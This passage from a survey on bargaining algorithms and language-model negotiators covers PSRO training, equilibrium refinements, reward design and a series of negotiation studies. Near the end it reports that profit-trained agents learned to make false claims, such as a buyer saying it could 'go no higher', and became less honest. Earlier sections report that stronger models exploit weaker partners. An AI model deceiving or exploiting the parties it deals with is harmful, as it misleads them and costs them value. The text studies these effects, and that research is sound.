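Step 4 keeps the tree small. A decision point's score is the new policy's gain there multiplied by how often players reach it, so a gain of 0.4 points at one reached half the time scores 0.2, while a gain of 2 points at one reached in 5% of games scores only 0.1. Without the limit of M decision points, the tree would grow to 3,000 or 4,000 decision points within five rounds of training.

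The tree leaves out the item values and the details of each proposal, but the policies still observe them because they play in the full game. The network's input includes whether the player's own outside offer is high or low, but not its exact value, so a trained policy has to choose whether to walk away without observing exactly what it would receive. This omission may affect how well the policies play.

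### Training against threats that players would carry out

The tree also lets the solver in step 2 look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which a payoff table does not. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would be worse off carrying out. Suppose player 1's outside offer is worth 3 points and player 2's is worth 5, and player 1 plans to walk away unless it gets at least 8. Player 2's best response is to propose the deal worth 8 to player 1 and 6 to itself, so this can be a Nash equilibrium. But if player 2 proposed the hats deal, player 1 would do better to accept it for 6 points than to walk away with 3.

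Konicki and colleagues suggest that strategies containing such threats may be especially easy to exploit in the full game, which would make them poor training opponents. The example also suggests that a new policy for player 2, trained against such a strategy, would learn to give in to a threat that a competent player 1 would never carry out. Nobody has yet tested either explanation.

To find a subgame perfect equilibrium, the algorithm solves the smallest subgames first, fixes their solutions and works outwards. This extends backward induction to games with hidden information. Within each subgame, it uses counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly plays through the tree and shifts each decision towards the moves that would have done better. In the bargaining trees, the worst regret in any subgame was roughly a thousand times smaller with this algorithm than with an ordinary equilibrium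 solver, so ordinary solvers evidently do not find subgame perfect equilibria by chance.

Hidden information still limits which threats the algorithm can rule out. A subgame can begin only at a position that the player to move can identify exactly, and no player may later confuse a position inside the subgame with one outside it. Almost no position in the full game qualifies, because the players' values are private. The simplified tree hides only whether each outside offer is high or low, so subgames appear once the players reveal this. The equilibria are therefore subgame perfect in the tree, but not necessarily in the full game.

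### What the better targets achieved

The experiments used pools of five to seven items, with the same constraints on values as Deal or No Deal. Konicki and colleagues generated five versions of the game with different pools, values and probabilities of a high outside offer. They ran the method 25 times for each setting and stopped after 30 rounds of training, or earlier if the new policies no longer improved on the current solution by more than 0.1.

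Tree-exploiting PSRO reached lower regret than ordinary PSRO in every setting, even when it added each new policy at only one decision point. It also ran faster, with its longest run taking 38 hours compared with 80 for ordinary PSRO.

The choice between ordinary and subgame perfect equilibria made a less consistent difference. For each run, Konicki and colleagues measured the area under the curve of regret over time, starting from round 5. A smaller area means the method approached equilibrium faster. They compared the observed difference in area with the differences produced by 1,000 random reshufflings of the runs. In the table, a positive difference favors training against subgame perfect equilibria. They measured regret in two ways because the final strategies can also come from either type of equilibrium.

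| Decision points extended (M) | Difference, final strategies from Nash equilibrium | p-value | Difference, final strategies from subgame perfect equilibrium | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.587 | 0.862 | 0.210 | 0.286 |
| 2 | −0.152 | 0.600 | −0.453 | 0.823 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.007 | 0.787 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.908 | 0.006 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| 16 | −0.209 | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.086 |

Three of the ten comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level, and all three favor subgame perfect equilibria. None would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.005. But if the choice of equilibrium made no difference, ten independent tests would produce three such results only about 1% of the time. The significant results come from M = 4 and M = 8, the settings with the lowest regret overall. The difference of 0.124 is the smallest in the table but has one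 of the lowest p-values, so either those runs varied very little or the figure is a misprint.

Training against subgame perfect equilibria also took less time than training against ordinary ones. With M = 8 and final strategies from Nash equilibria, the longest run took 6 hours instead of 19. With M = 4, it took 3 hours instead of 11.

Larger trees probably did worse because the method simulates a fixed number of games per round, which leaves fewer games to estimate each payoff as the number of new branches grows. Konicki and colleagues simulated only 100 games per round for bargaining, so a larger budget might favor larger values of M.

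These results measure how quickly the players learned. They do not show whether the trained players revealed high outside offers and hid low ones, as the example predicts, or how often they walked away from deals that would have helped both sides.

### Learning to bargain from recorded games

Konicki's method can simulate as many games as it needs, but a company that wants to train a negotiator may have only records of past negotiations. Nguyen and Wellman studied this problem in a simpler item game with ten turns, a discount factor of 0.99 and no outside offers. Their version of PSRO, called COffeE-PSRO, first trains four neural networks on the records to predict the result of each move, then uses them in place of the simulator.

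The main danger is that a policy will learn to exploit errors in the predictions. The program therefore measures how much the four networks disagree about the payoffs and subtracts a penalty:

expected payoff − λ × disagreement.

With λ = 4, a deal that the networks estimate at 7 points with a disagreement of 0.2 scores 6.2, while one they estimate at 8 points with a disagreement of 1 scores 4. The policy learns to prefer the first deal, whose value is more certain.

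This would be enough for a single learner, but in a game the program also has to check whether the other player could gain by acting differently, and the recordings may not cover that. Early in training, the program therefore plays some games against an opponent that moves at random. In those games, it rewards the policy only for reaching positions where the networks agree. It also chooses training opponents cautiously, by comparing the lowest plausible payoff of the current strategy with the highest plausible payoff of each alternative.

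Nguyen and Wellman tested the program on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games. The players in those games either moved at random or followed one of five equilibrium strategies that ordinary PSRO had found. The table shows the two players' combined regret, averaged over ten runs. The items were worth a total of between 5 and 10 points to each player.

| Recordings | COffeE-PSRO | Without caution | Without caution, partly imitating the recordings |
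|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random games | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 random games | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 random games | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 500 equilibrium games | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 equilibrium games | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 equilibrium games | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

Caution helped most when the recorded players had moved at random. Such games contain little information about good play, so the networks' predictions are least reliable where they matter most. With recordings of equilibrium play, COffeE-PSRO and the version without caution did not differ significantly. Too much caution was harmful. On 1,000 random games, raising λ from 4 to 6 increased regret from 2.12 to 3.75, because the policy avoided valuable strategies that the recordings did not cover well.

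Surprisingly, imitation reduced regret (last column) when the recorded players were random and increased it when they were good. The demand game shows how this can happen. Suppose that in half the recordings player 1 demands 80 points and player 2 demands 20, and in the other half they do the reverse. Every recorded game is efficient, and each player averages 50 points. An imitator that makes each demand half the time averages only 30 against a copy of itself, because the two demands often exceed the 100 points available or leave some unclaimed. It could get 40 against the same copy by always demanding 80, so the mixture isn't an equilibrium, even though each recorded game is.

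The recordings also include both players' private values, which records of real negotiations would usually lack. Private outside offers would make this problem worse, because if someone walked away from an offer of 6 points, the record would show only that 6 was not enough.

### Language models in the item game

A language model can start bargaining without records of the particular game or training on it, because the prompt can describe the rules. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) treats each model as a meta-strategy, a rule that turns a description of a bargaining problem into a way of playing it. It compares models by building a meta-game from the results, as Li and Wellman did with training methods.

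The six versions of the item game differ in the discount factor, the number of rounds and the size of the pool. Each player has a private outside offer. The players are language models, two policies trained by reinforcement learning, and fixed strategies that include a hardliner. The study compares them on regret, the players' combined payoff and the fairness of the division.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small, general reasoning model with no bargaining practice, led on most of these measures. The only strong best response to it was R-NaD, the self-play method that also had the lowest regret in Li and Wellman's comparison. If everyone used o3-mini, a player could therefore gain by switching to a policy trained for this one game.

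Some agents that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 made a more basic mistake. Against the hardliner, they accepted offers worth less than their outside offers in about half of their turns. A player can avoid this mistake without modeling its partner, by comparing two numbers it already knows. The trained policies of Konicki and colleagues had less information, because they saw only whether their own outside offer was high or low.

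This mistake does not always show up in the players' combined payoff. Suppose that player 2 in the item example is a hardliner that demands the book and the balls, the only items it values, and leaves player 1 with the hats, worth 6 points to player 1. If player 1's outside offer is worth 7 and player 2's is worth 5, player 1 loses a point by accepting, but the total rises from 12 to 16. An experimenter who looked only at the total would count this as a success, but would see the loss by comparing each player's payoff with its own outside offer.

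o3-mini and Claude 3.7 both date from early 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Newer results suggest that the basic mistake becomes rare as models improve. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who privately knows the demand for a product negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models, which would be just as easy to add in the item game.

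### Do stronger negotiators leave their partners better off?

Smithline and colleagues found that the agents that bargained best for themselves also tended to create more value and divide it more fairly. This is encouraging because it suggests that a self-interested developer and an outside observer who cares about social outcomes would choose similar agents.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to study the effects of model capability, the number of players (up to ten) and the degree of competition. It measures capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of model answers. The three games are dividing items, bargaining over a treaty, and participatory budgeting, in which the players decide together which projects to fund.

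More capable models increased the total value of the agreements, as Smithline and colleagues would predict, but they also took more of that value from weaker partners. The change from fair to exploitative play already occurred within the range of current leading models. Replacing a model with a more capable one sometimes left at least one party worse off.

Both results can be true of the same agents. Consider three deals in the item example, this time without outside offers. Player 1 is the agent that becomes more capable:

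| Player 1 takes | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hat, two balls | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Both hats, two balls | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Both hats, three balls | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Two weak players might settle on the first deal, which gives player 2 a hat it does not value. A stronger player 1 would notice this and ask for the second hat. That raises the total by 3 points without reducing player 2's payoff, although player 2's share of the total falls. If player 1 also gets the third ball, the total is still 2 points higher than at the start, but player 2 is 2 points worse off. Player 1 benefits from skill at both finding efficient deals and claiming value, and the sum of payoffs does not separate the two.

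The result also depends on the fairness standard. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis with the same title, measured exploitation against the Nash bargaining solution in the first two games. In the budgeting game, it used a rule that divides costs according to how much each player benefits. In the item example, the Nash solution gives player 1 only the two hats, worth 6 points in total. By that standard, player 1 takes too much in the second deal as well as the third, even though the second leaves nobody worse off than at the start.

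The studies may also differ in which opponents the strong agents face. In a meta-game, weak agents tend to drop out of the equilibrium mixture, like the pushovers in the earlier invented example, so being able to exploit them does not lower an agent's regret. Zhang and colleagues deliberately paired strong models with weak ones, where exploiting the opponent raises an agent's payoff. This is probably the most important difference, because an agent can be efficient and fair with its equals and still take advantage of a weaker partner.

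The effect of differences in capability also depends on the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that these differences had less effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. The thesis had reported that exploitation was strongest in item division and diplomatic accords, apparently an earlier version of the treaty game, so the ranking of the games may depend on design details. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that greater capability no longer produced steady gains when competition was intense, and that a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help. This is consistent with o3-mini's lead, since a model trained to reason can negotiate better even if giving it more time adds little.

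A study's results can also depend on which models it uses. Liang and Xu found that capability mainly determined how much value a pair created. Before discounting for delay, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the greatest possible surplus and the weakest 91.0%. The strongest models took slightly longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75, because they made and rejected more proposals. Theory predicts an average of 1.25 rounds. Across all nine models, delay would eliminate between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible surplus, depending on how impatient the parties are.

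Who got the surplus depended more on the company that made the model. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Among models from the same company, stronger ones took more from weaker ones. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. This pattern did not always hold between companies. The strongest Qwen model created a lot of value but kept only 27% of it when it sold to other companies' models, the lowest share of any seller.

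This offers another way to reconcile the two findings. A study of a few models may by chance include capable ones that concede a lot, which makes capability look harmless. With more than 30 models, such differences are more likely to average out, and the tendency of stronger agents to claim more remains.

The person who deploys an agent can also use the prompt to tell it how patient to be. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the discount factors in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that the design could explain. A real negotiator's patience depends on how much it loses by waiting, but a company can instruct its agent to act more patient than the company is. A weaker model with a better prompt might therefore do as well as a stronger one.

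Outside offers could protect weaker agents too. In the last table, a player 2 with an outside offer worth 5 would refuse the third deal, and player 1 would have to settle for the second. This works only if the weaker agent refuses, and some of the Claude 3.7 agents often failed to. To measure how much outside offers help, researchers could pair strong and weak models in the same item game with and without them, and report how much each player gained over its fallback.

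## Training language models to haggle over a price

Players in the item game can compensate each other only with items from the pool, so they can't reach some valuable deals. With money, a buyer and a seller can divide the gain from a trade in any proportion by haggling over one price. The remaining difficulty is that neither knows the worst price the other can accept.

### Two private price limits

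The seller has a limit s, the lowest price it should accept, and the buyer has a limit b, the highest it should pay. These limits often come from outside offers. The zone of possible agreement is the range of prices from s to b, and the surplus is b − s. With limits of $40 and $50, a price of $43 gives the seller $3 and the buyer $7, or 30% and 70% of the surplus. If b is below s, there is no zone and both players should walk away.

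If both players revealed their true limits, they could split the difference whenever the buyer's limit was above the seller's. But a buyer who would pay $50 gets a better price by claiming a limit of $45, and the seller is similarly tempted to claim a limit higher than the real one. When both exaggerate, they can miss a trade that would have benefited them both.

Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Both players name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with limit s asks for 2s/3 + 25 and a buyer with limit b bids 2b/3 + 8.33. A seller with a limit of $40 then asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a limit of $60 bids $48.33, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of $20. Players trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least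 $25, as it does for 56% of the pairs who could gain from trading. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the players still obtain 84% of the possible gains.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no other rules would give these players more on average. Their argument first replaces the negotiation with a broker, who asks both players for their limits, works out what each would have done in the equilibrium of the original game, and imposes the result. Neither player gains by lying to this broker, so it is enough to check whether any broker can arrange every worthwhile trade without giving either player a reason to lie.

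The broker can remove the buyer's reason to understate its limit by charging it the seller's limit, which the buyer cannot influence. Paying the seller the buyer's limit likewise removes the seller's reason to overstate its own. If the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the broker collects $40 and pays out $60. Over all pairs, it loses an average of $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme that completes every worthwhile trade can cost less, so without a subsidy some of those trades have to fail.

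The theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that each can fall anywhere in its range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that the players are risk-neutral and free to refuse to take part. If the seller's limit can instead only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 completes every worthwhile trade. Finally, the theorem assumes that the value of the item and the value of money simply add up. Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped this last assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and found cases in which efficient trade is possible.

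### A tournament of 15,000 negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models haggle over products from Craigslist and Amazon. The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and they alternate for up to ten rounds. The models submit binding offers separately from their messages, so it is always clear what they have agreed to. Each of the 25 buyer-seller pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, 200 of which had no price acceptable to both sides.

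For a Craigslist item listed at $200, the experimenters drew the seller's limit from $60 to $90 and the buyer's from $40 to $210. Because these ranges overlap, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade. A fixed price of $90 would still complete 89% of them, because every seller would accept it and so would most buyers with something to gain.

The table covers the 400 products with a zone. The surplus shares include only completed deals, and DeepSeek's deal rates are calculated from its average surplus over all negotiations.

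| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | about 94% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

All five models date from 2025, so the leader's strategy matters more than the ranking. As a seller, the leader, OpenAI's o3, opened at 3.04 times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller, but as a buyer it conceded the slowest. The game has no penalty for delay, so an extreme opening does little harm if the seller comes down in time.

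Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller discovers what each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself. Flash conceded the fastest of the buyers but still closed the fewest deals. With only five models, though, the opening price could be a proxy for other differences in skill. Having one model play with both kinds of opening would separate the effect of the opening price from that of skill.

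When no price fell within both sides' limits, any deal meant that at least one side had broken its limit. Sellers did this more often than buyers, mostly when they faced o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Flash did so in 9.5%, while o3 never sold to itself at a loss.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller open models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B). The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then practiced against GPT-4.1 using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method plays the same negotiation several times, here eight, and gives each attempt the advantage

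(R − R̄) / σ,

where R is its reward, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the moves in above-average attempts more likely.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, and reinforcement learning then removed the gain. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model captured 22.4% of the surplus before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after reinforcement learning. Deal rates usually fell after imitation and rose after reinforcement learning. As a seller, the 14B model closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Results against o3-mini, which neither stage of training used, followed the same pattern.

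The models trained by imitation had learned more than a set of prices. On the cheapest fifth of products, where there is little room for error, the untrained 8B buyer captured only 1.8% of the surplus when bargaining with o3-mini. After imitation it captured 31.5%, close to its share on expensive products, but reinforcement learning undid this gain too.

### What the reward paid for

The reward for each negotiation was

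R = 0.5P + 0.5E + 0.5C + U.

- P is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a readable command.
- E is the fraction of those commands that run successfully.
- C measures consistency. It starts at 1 and drops by 0.5 if the agent accepts a deal worse than one it rejected, and by another 0.5 if it proposes terms worse than those its opponent already rejected.
- U is the agent's share of the surplus. It is zero if there is no deal, and also if the deal breaks the agent's own limit.

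Bergemann and colleagues blame the last term. Closing a deal can make U positive, but walking away never can, which favors agreement. Selling at a loss scores zero, the same as walking away, so the reward does not discourage it. This is consistent with the 8B seller's results against o3-mini when there was no zone of possible agreement. It sold at a loss in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller never exceeded 0.25%, so the flaw does not affect every model equally.

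The explanation works less well for the lost surplus, because training lowered U, the term that was supposed to make the buyer close deals. After imitation, the 8B buyer closed 69.8% of worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1 at an average share of 40.8%, so its U averaged about 0.28. After reinforcement learning, its share was 20.4%, so U could not have averaged more than about 0.20 even if every negotiation had ended in a deal.

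The consistency term may have encouraged early acceptance, because an agent that accepts the first offer cannot lose points for consistency, whereas one that keeps bargaining can. Suppose an agent with perfect formatting accepts the first offer it receives, for 20% of the surplus. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.70. A second agent bargains its way to 40% but once proposes terms worse than those its opponent already rejected. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.65. Training without the consistency term would be a simple way to test this explanation.

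Reinforcement learning improved the 14B seller's results against GPT-4.1. Before training, the seller earned about 38% of the surplus per worthwhile negotiation, counting failures as zero. Imitation made it too selective, and it closed only half its deals. Its share of the surplus in the deals it closed averaged no more than 68% in any price range, so it earned at most 34% per negotiation. Reinforcement learning then raised that to 40%.

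### A buyer that learned to hold out

Reinforcement learning can also make a negotiator much tougher. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30B Qwen3 model as a buyer, with no imitation stage. Its opponent was a fixed copy of the untrained model, and the program stopped this seller from accepting a price below its limit. A deal at price p gave the buyer a reward of

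(b − p) / |b − s|,

and no deal gave zero. A badly formatted message or an offer above the buyer's own limit ended the game with a reward of −1.

The buyer changed its approach several times over 60 training steps. It first learned to open with much lower offers, and by about step 12 these were so low that the seller often refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers until the agreement rate recovered. From step 30 it lowered them again, but it negotiated for longer and still closed about 90% of worthwhile deals.

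The table gives results on 128 products that were not used in training:

| Buyer | Deals | Share of surplus | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.34 |
| Untrained Qwen3 30B | 73.4% | 23.9% | 0.01 |

Training also cut the rate of offers above the buyer's limit from 10.35% to 0.10%.

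The trained buyer then faced GPT-5.4, a seller it had not met in training. It did not soften its demands enough for this tougher opponent and closed 75.0% of deals, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus, but the two figures cannot both be right if failed deals score zero. If 0.408 is the share, the reward should be about 0.31, which is still well above GPT-5.4's. The trained buyer also beat the other models against sellers told to beg, insult or refuse nearly everything, although it captured only 13.3% of the surplus from sellers told to refuse.

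Liu and colleagues attribute the final phase to persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned when this particular seller gives in, and the messages may have mattered little. Sending the same offers with neutral messages would show how much their wording contributes.

Like Bergemann's agents, the buyer in this experiment received zero for a failed negotiation, yet it learned to risk failure for a better price. The zero reward for no deal therefore cannot by itself explain why Bergemann's agents became softer. The two studies also differ in opponent, model and the other terms of the reward.

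### The no-deal penalty as a disagreement payoff

An agent that maximizes its reward should accept any deal that earns more reward than no deal. The experimenter therefore sets the agent's disagreement payoff by choosing the reward for no deal, regardless of the price limit in the prompt.

Take a buyer with a limit of $50 and a seller with a limit of $40, and measure rewards as a fraction of the $10 surplus. The table compares three ways of scoring the same outcomes:

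| Outcome for the buyer | Losses count, no deal is 0 | Losses score 0, no deal is 0 | Losses count, no deal is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at $45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walks away | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Buys at $52 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Under the first rule, the buyer should refuse to pay $52. Under the second, which is how Bergemann's U works, it has no reason to prefer paying or refusing. Under the third, it should pay, because a loss of $2 is better than a penalty equivalent to $3. The penalty raises the highest price it should pay from $50 to $53.

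A penalty for failing to reach a deal also makes an agent more cautious when every available deal is worthwhile. Suppose the buyer can take 40% of the surplus now or hold out for 70% and risk getting nothing. If failing to reach a deal scores zero, the buyer should hold out when its chance of success is above 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. With a penalty of 0.3, it needs a chance above 70%.

If both sides adapt to the penalty, the split can change. Let x be the buyer's share and let the seller's disagreement payoff be zero. The Nash bargaining solution then maximizes (x + 0.3)(1 − x), which gives the buyer 35% instead of 50%. A fixed opponent cannot learn to exploit the penalty, so training against one may understate how much the penalty hurts the buyer.

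### Four sizes of seller

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers with a penalty of 0.3 for failing to reach a deal. The reward for a deal ranges from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, minus small penalties for formatting errors and long negotiations. Each contract has 7 to 10 terms. The two sides always want opposite things on some terms, such as price, but on others they may agree or may care by different amounts, so that both can gain by trading concessions.

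Even the worst contract therefore beats no deal, which is consistent with the rules of the game, since the seller has no outside offer. An agent trained this way could do badly in a market where it did have an outside offer, because accepting a terrible contract was never a mistake in training.

They used GRPO to train four versions of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each seller played 1,152 negotiations. The table shows average scores, where a negotiation that ends without a deal scores −0.3. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Training ran for 104 steps at the standard rate and 56 steps at triple that rate.

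| Seller | Untrained | Standard learning rate | Tripled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

As sellers, Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and Terra 0.504. At the standard rate, the smallest model seems unable to learn to negotiate, and the benefit of training seems to grow with model size. Tripling the rate weakens both conclusions. The two smallest models also differ in design from the others, and each version was trained only once, so these results do not establish a scaling law.

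The penalty did not stop the 2.3B model from losing deals. At the standard rate, its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9% while the value of each deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496, and the two effects canceled out. The 12B and 31B models had closed every deal before training, so all their improvement came from better terms.

Most of that improvement came from the terms on which buyer and seller have opposing interests. After training at the standard rate, the buyers' losses equaled 88% of the 12B seller's gain and 93% of the 31B seller's. At the tripled rate, they were about half of the sellers' gains, and the total value of the deals rose. The larger sellers also learned to name terms in their first message. The 31B model did so in 26.0% of negotiations before training and 99.7% after training at the tripled rate. Its openings would have scored 0.757 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and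 the final deals scored 0.135 less. Opening high and then conceding resembles o3's approach. However, the 4.5B model gained the most at the tripled rate, even though it named terms in only 20.7% of its openings.

Testing against only one new buyer could have been misleading. A 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate improved by 0.112 against Terra, which comes from the same company as the training buyers, but scored 0.012 lower than before training against Sonnet 5, a drop that could be due to chance. On used cars, which Tabacof and Joglekar kept out of training, only two of the eight improvements were statistically clear, but there were just 128 negotiations per seller.

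### Training on item division

Two studies from August 2026 trained language models on Deal or No Deal. In both, failing to agree scores zero.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model separately on six games, using a recipe they call SocialRL. For item division, they compare each deal with a reference point m, the most a player can get from an efficient deal in which neither player prefers the other's items. The reward is an S-shaped function of z, the player's score divided by 10. It rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 and is steepest at z = m.

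This curve also changes how much risk an agent should take. In the example with one book, two hats and three balls, player 1's reference point is 8 points. Its reward is 0.35 for a deal worth 6 points and 0.68 for one worth 8, so it should hold out for 8 if its chance of success is above 52%. If the reward were simply the number of points, it would need a chance above 75%. The curve therefore encourages the agent to risk ending with no deal, which is the opposite effect of a no-deal penalty, even though the reward for no deal is still zero.

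Training raised the model's average score on item division from 0.583 to 0.656, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.653) and slightly below GPT-5.5 (0.665). The skill did not carry over to haggling. The table shows scores in two price games, Craigslist and Marketplace, after training on different games:

| Trained on | Craigslist score | Marketplace score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.318 | 0.174 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.282 | 0.150 |
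| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.491 |
| Marketplace | 0.502 | 0.838 |

Training on either price game raised scores on the other, but training on item division slightly lowered both. Reinforcement learning alone also failed on Craigslist, because the untrained model almost never tried the low opening offers that work there. Hua and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples of such bargaining, and reinforcement learning could then build on them. Imitation and reinforcement learning can therefore work together, even though they had opposite effects on Bergemann's models.

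The second study, *IB-RL*, trains two separate models against each other, each for its own payoff, and compares them with models trained against a fixed partner. The table gives agreement rates for the 9B models. None of them had trained against GLM-5.2, and only one had trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Training | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With GLM-5.2 | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against fixed Qwen | 59.6% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
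| Against fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| Together, first model | 98.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Together, second model | 92.7% | 92.9% | 70.6% |

Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first of the models trained together averaged about 5.7 of 10 points per game, counting failures as zero, while the model trained against DeepSeek averaged 5.3. The models trained together therefore did not get their extra deals by conceding all the points.

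*IB-RL* attributes the weakness of the other models to overfitting. The results for the model trained against Qwen support this, since its agreement rate fell from 89.7% with Qwen to 59.6% with DeepSeek. The model trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2 than with DeepSeek, so its trouble with a copy of itself may come from pairing two stubborn negotiators rather than from overfitting. The two models trained together still developed shared habits, agreeing 97.4% of the time with each other but only about 71% of the time with copies of themselves.

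### Stronger bargainers and false claims

Training on profit alone reinforces false statements whenever they improve the price. In one negotiation, Liu's trained buyer had a limit of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could "go no higher", and the seller accepted. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its second turn.

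In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured honesty directly. Buyers and sellers exchanged messages and simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. Depending on the game, both, one or neither knew the other's limit. The experimenters chose limits so that a deal was always worthwhile. For a kilogram of rice, for instance, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The ranges meet only at $2.10, so a fixed price of that amount would always work and the impossibility theorem does not apply. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time.

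GPT-5.2 rated how honest the informed player was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even at its own expense. When only one player knew both limits, that player's average was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models. A score of 1 means that its claims were misleading but technically true. The uninformed players were slightly too trusting, but this did not help the informed ones. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, with failed deals counted as zero:

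| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% |

In every case the uninformed player got more than half, the reverse of what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed player's ambitious opening price, which the informed player conceded towards instead of using its private information.

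They then trained agents with reinforcement learning to maximize profit. The agents became better at bargaining and less honest. When both sides were trained together, sellers became aggressive and took more of the surplus, so the split was still uneven. The two sides together also earned less than before training.

A penalty for false claims would be harder to apply than one for breaking a price limit. A program can compare a price with a limit, but a person or another model has to judge whether a message misleads. Agents could also learn to mislead in ways that the judge misses.

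### Knowing what the other side wants

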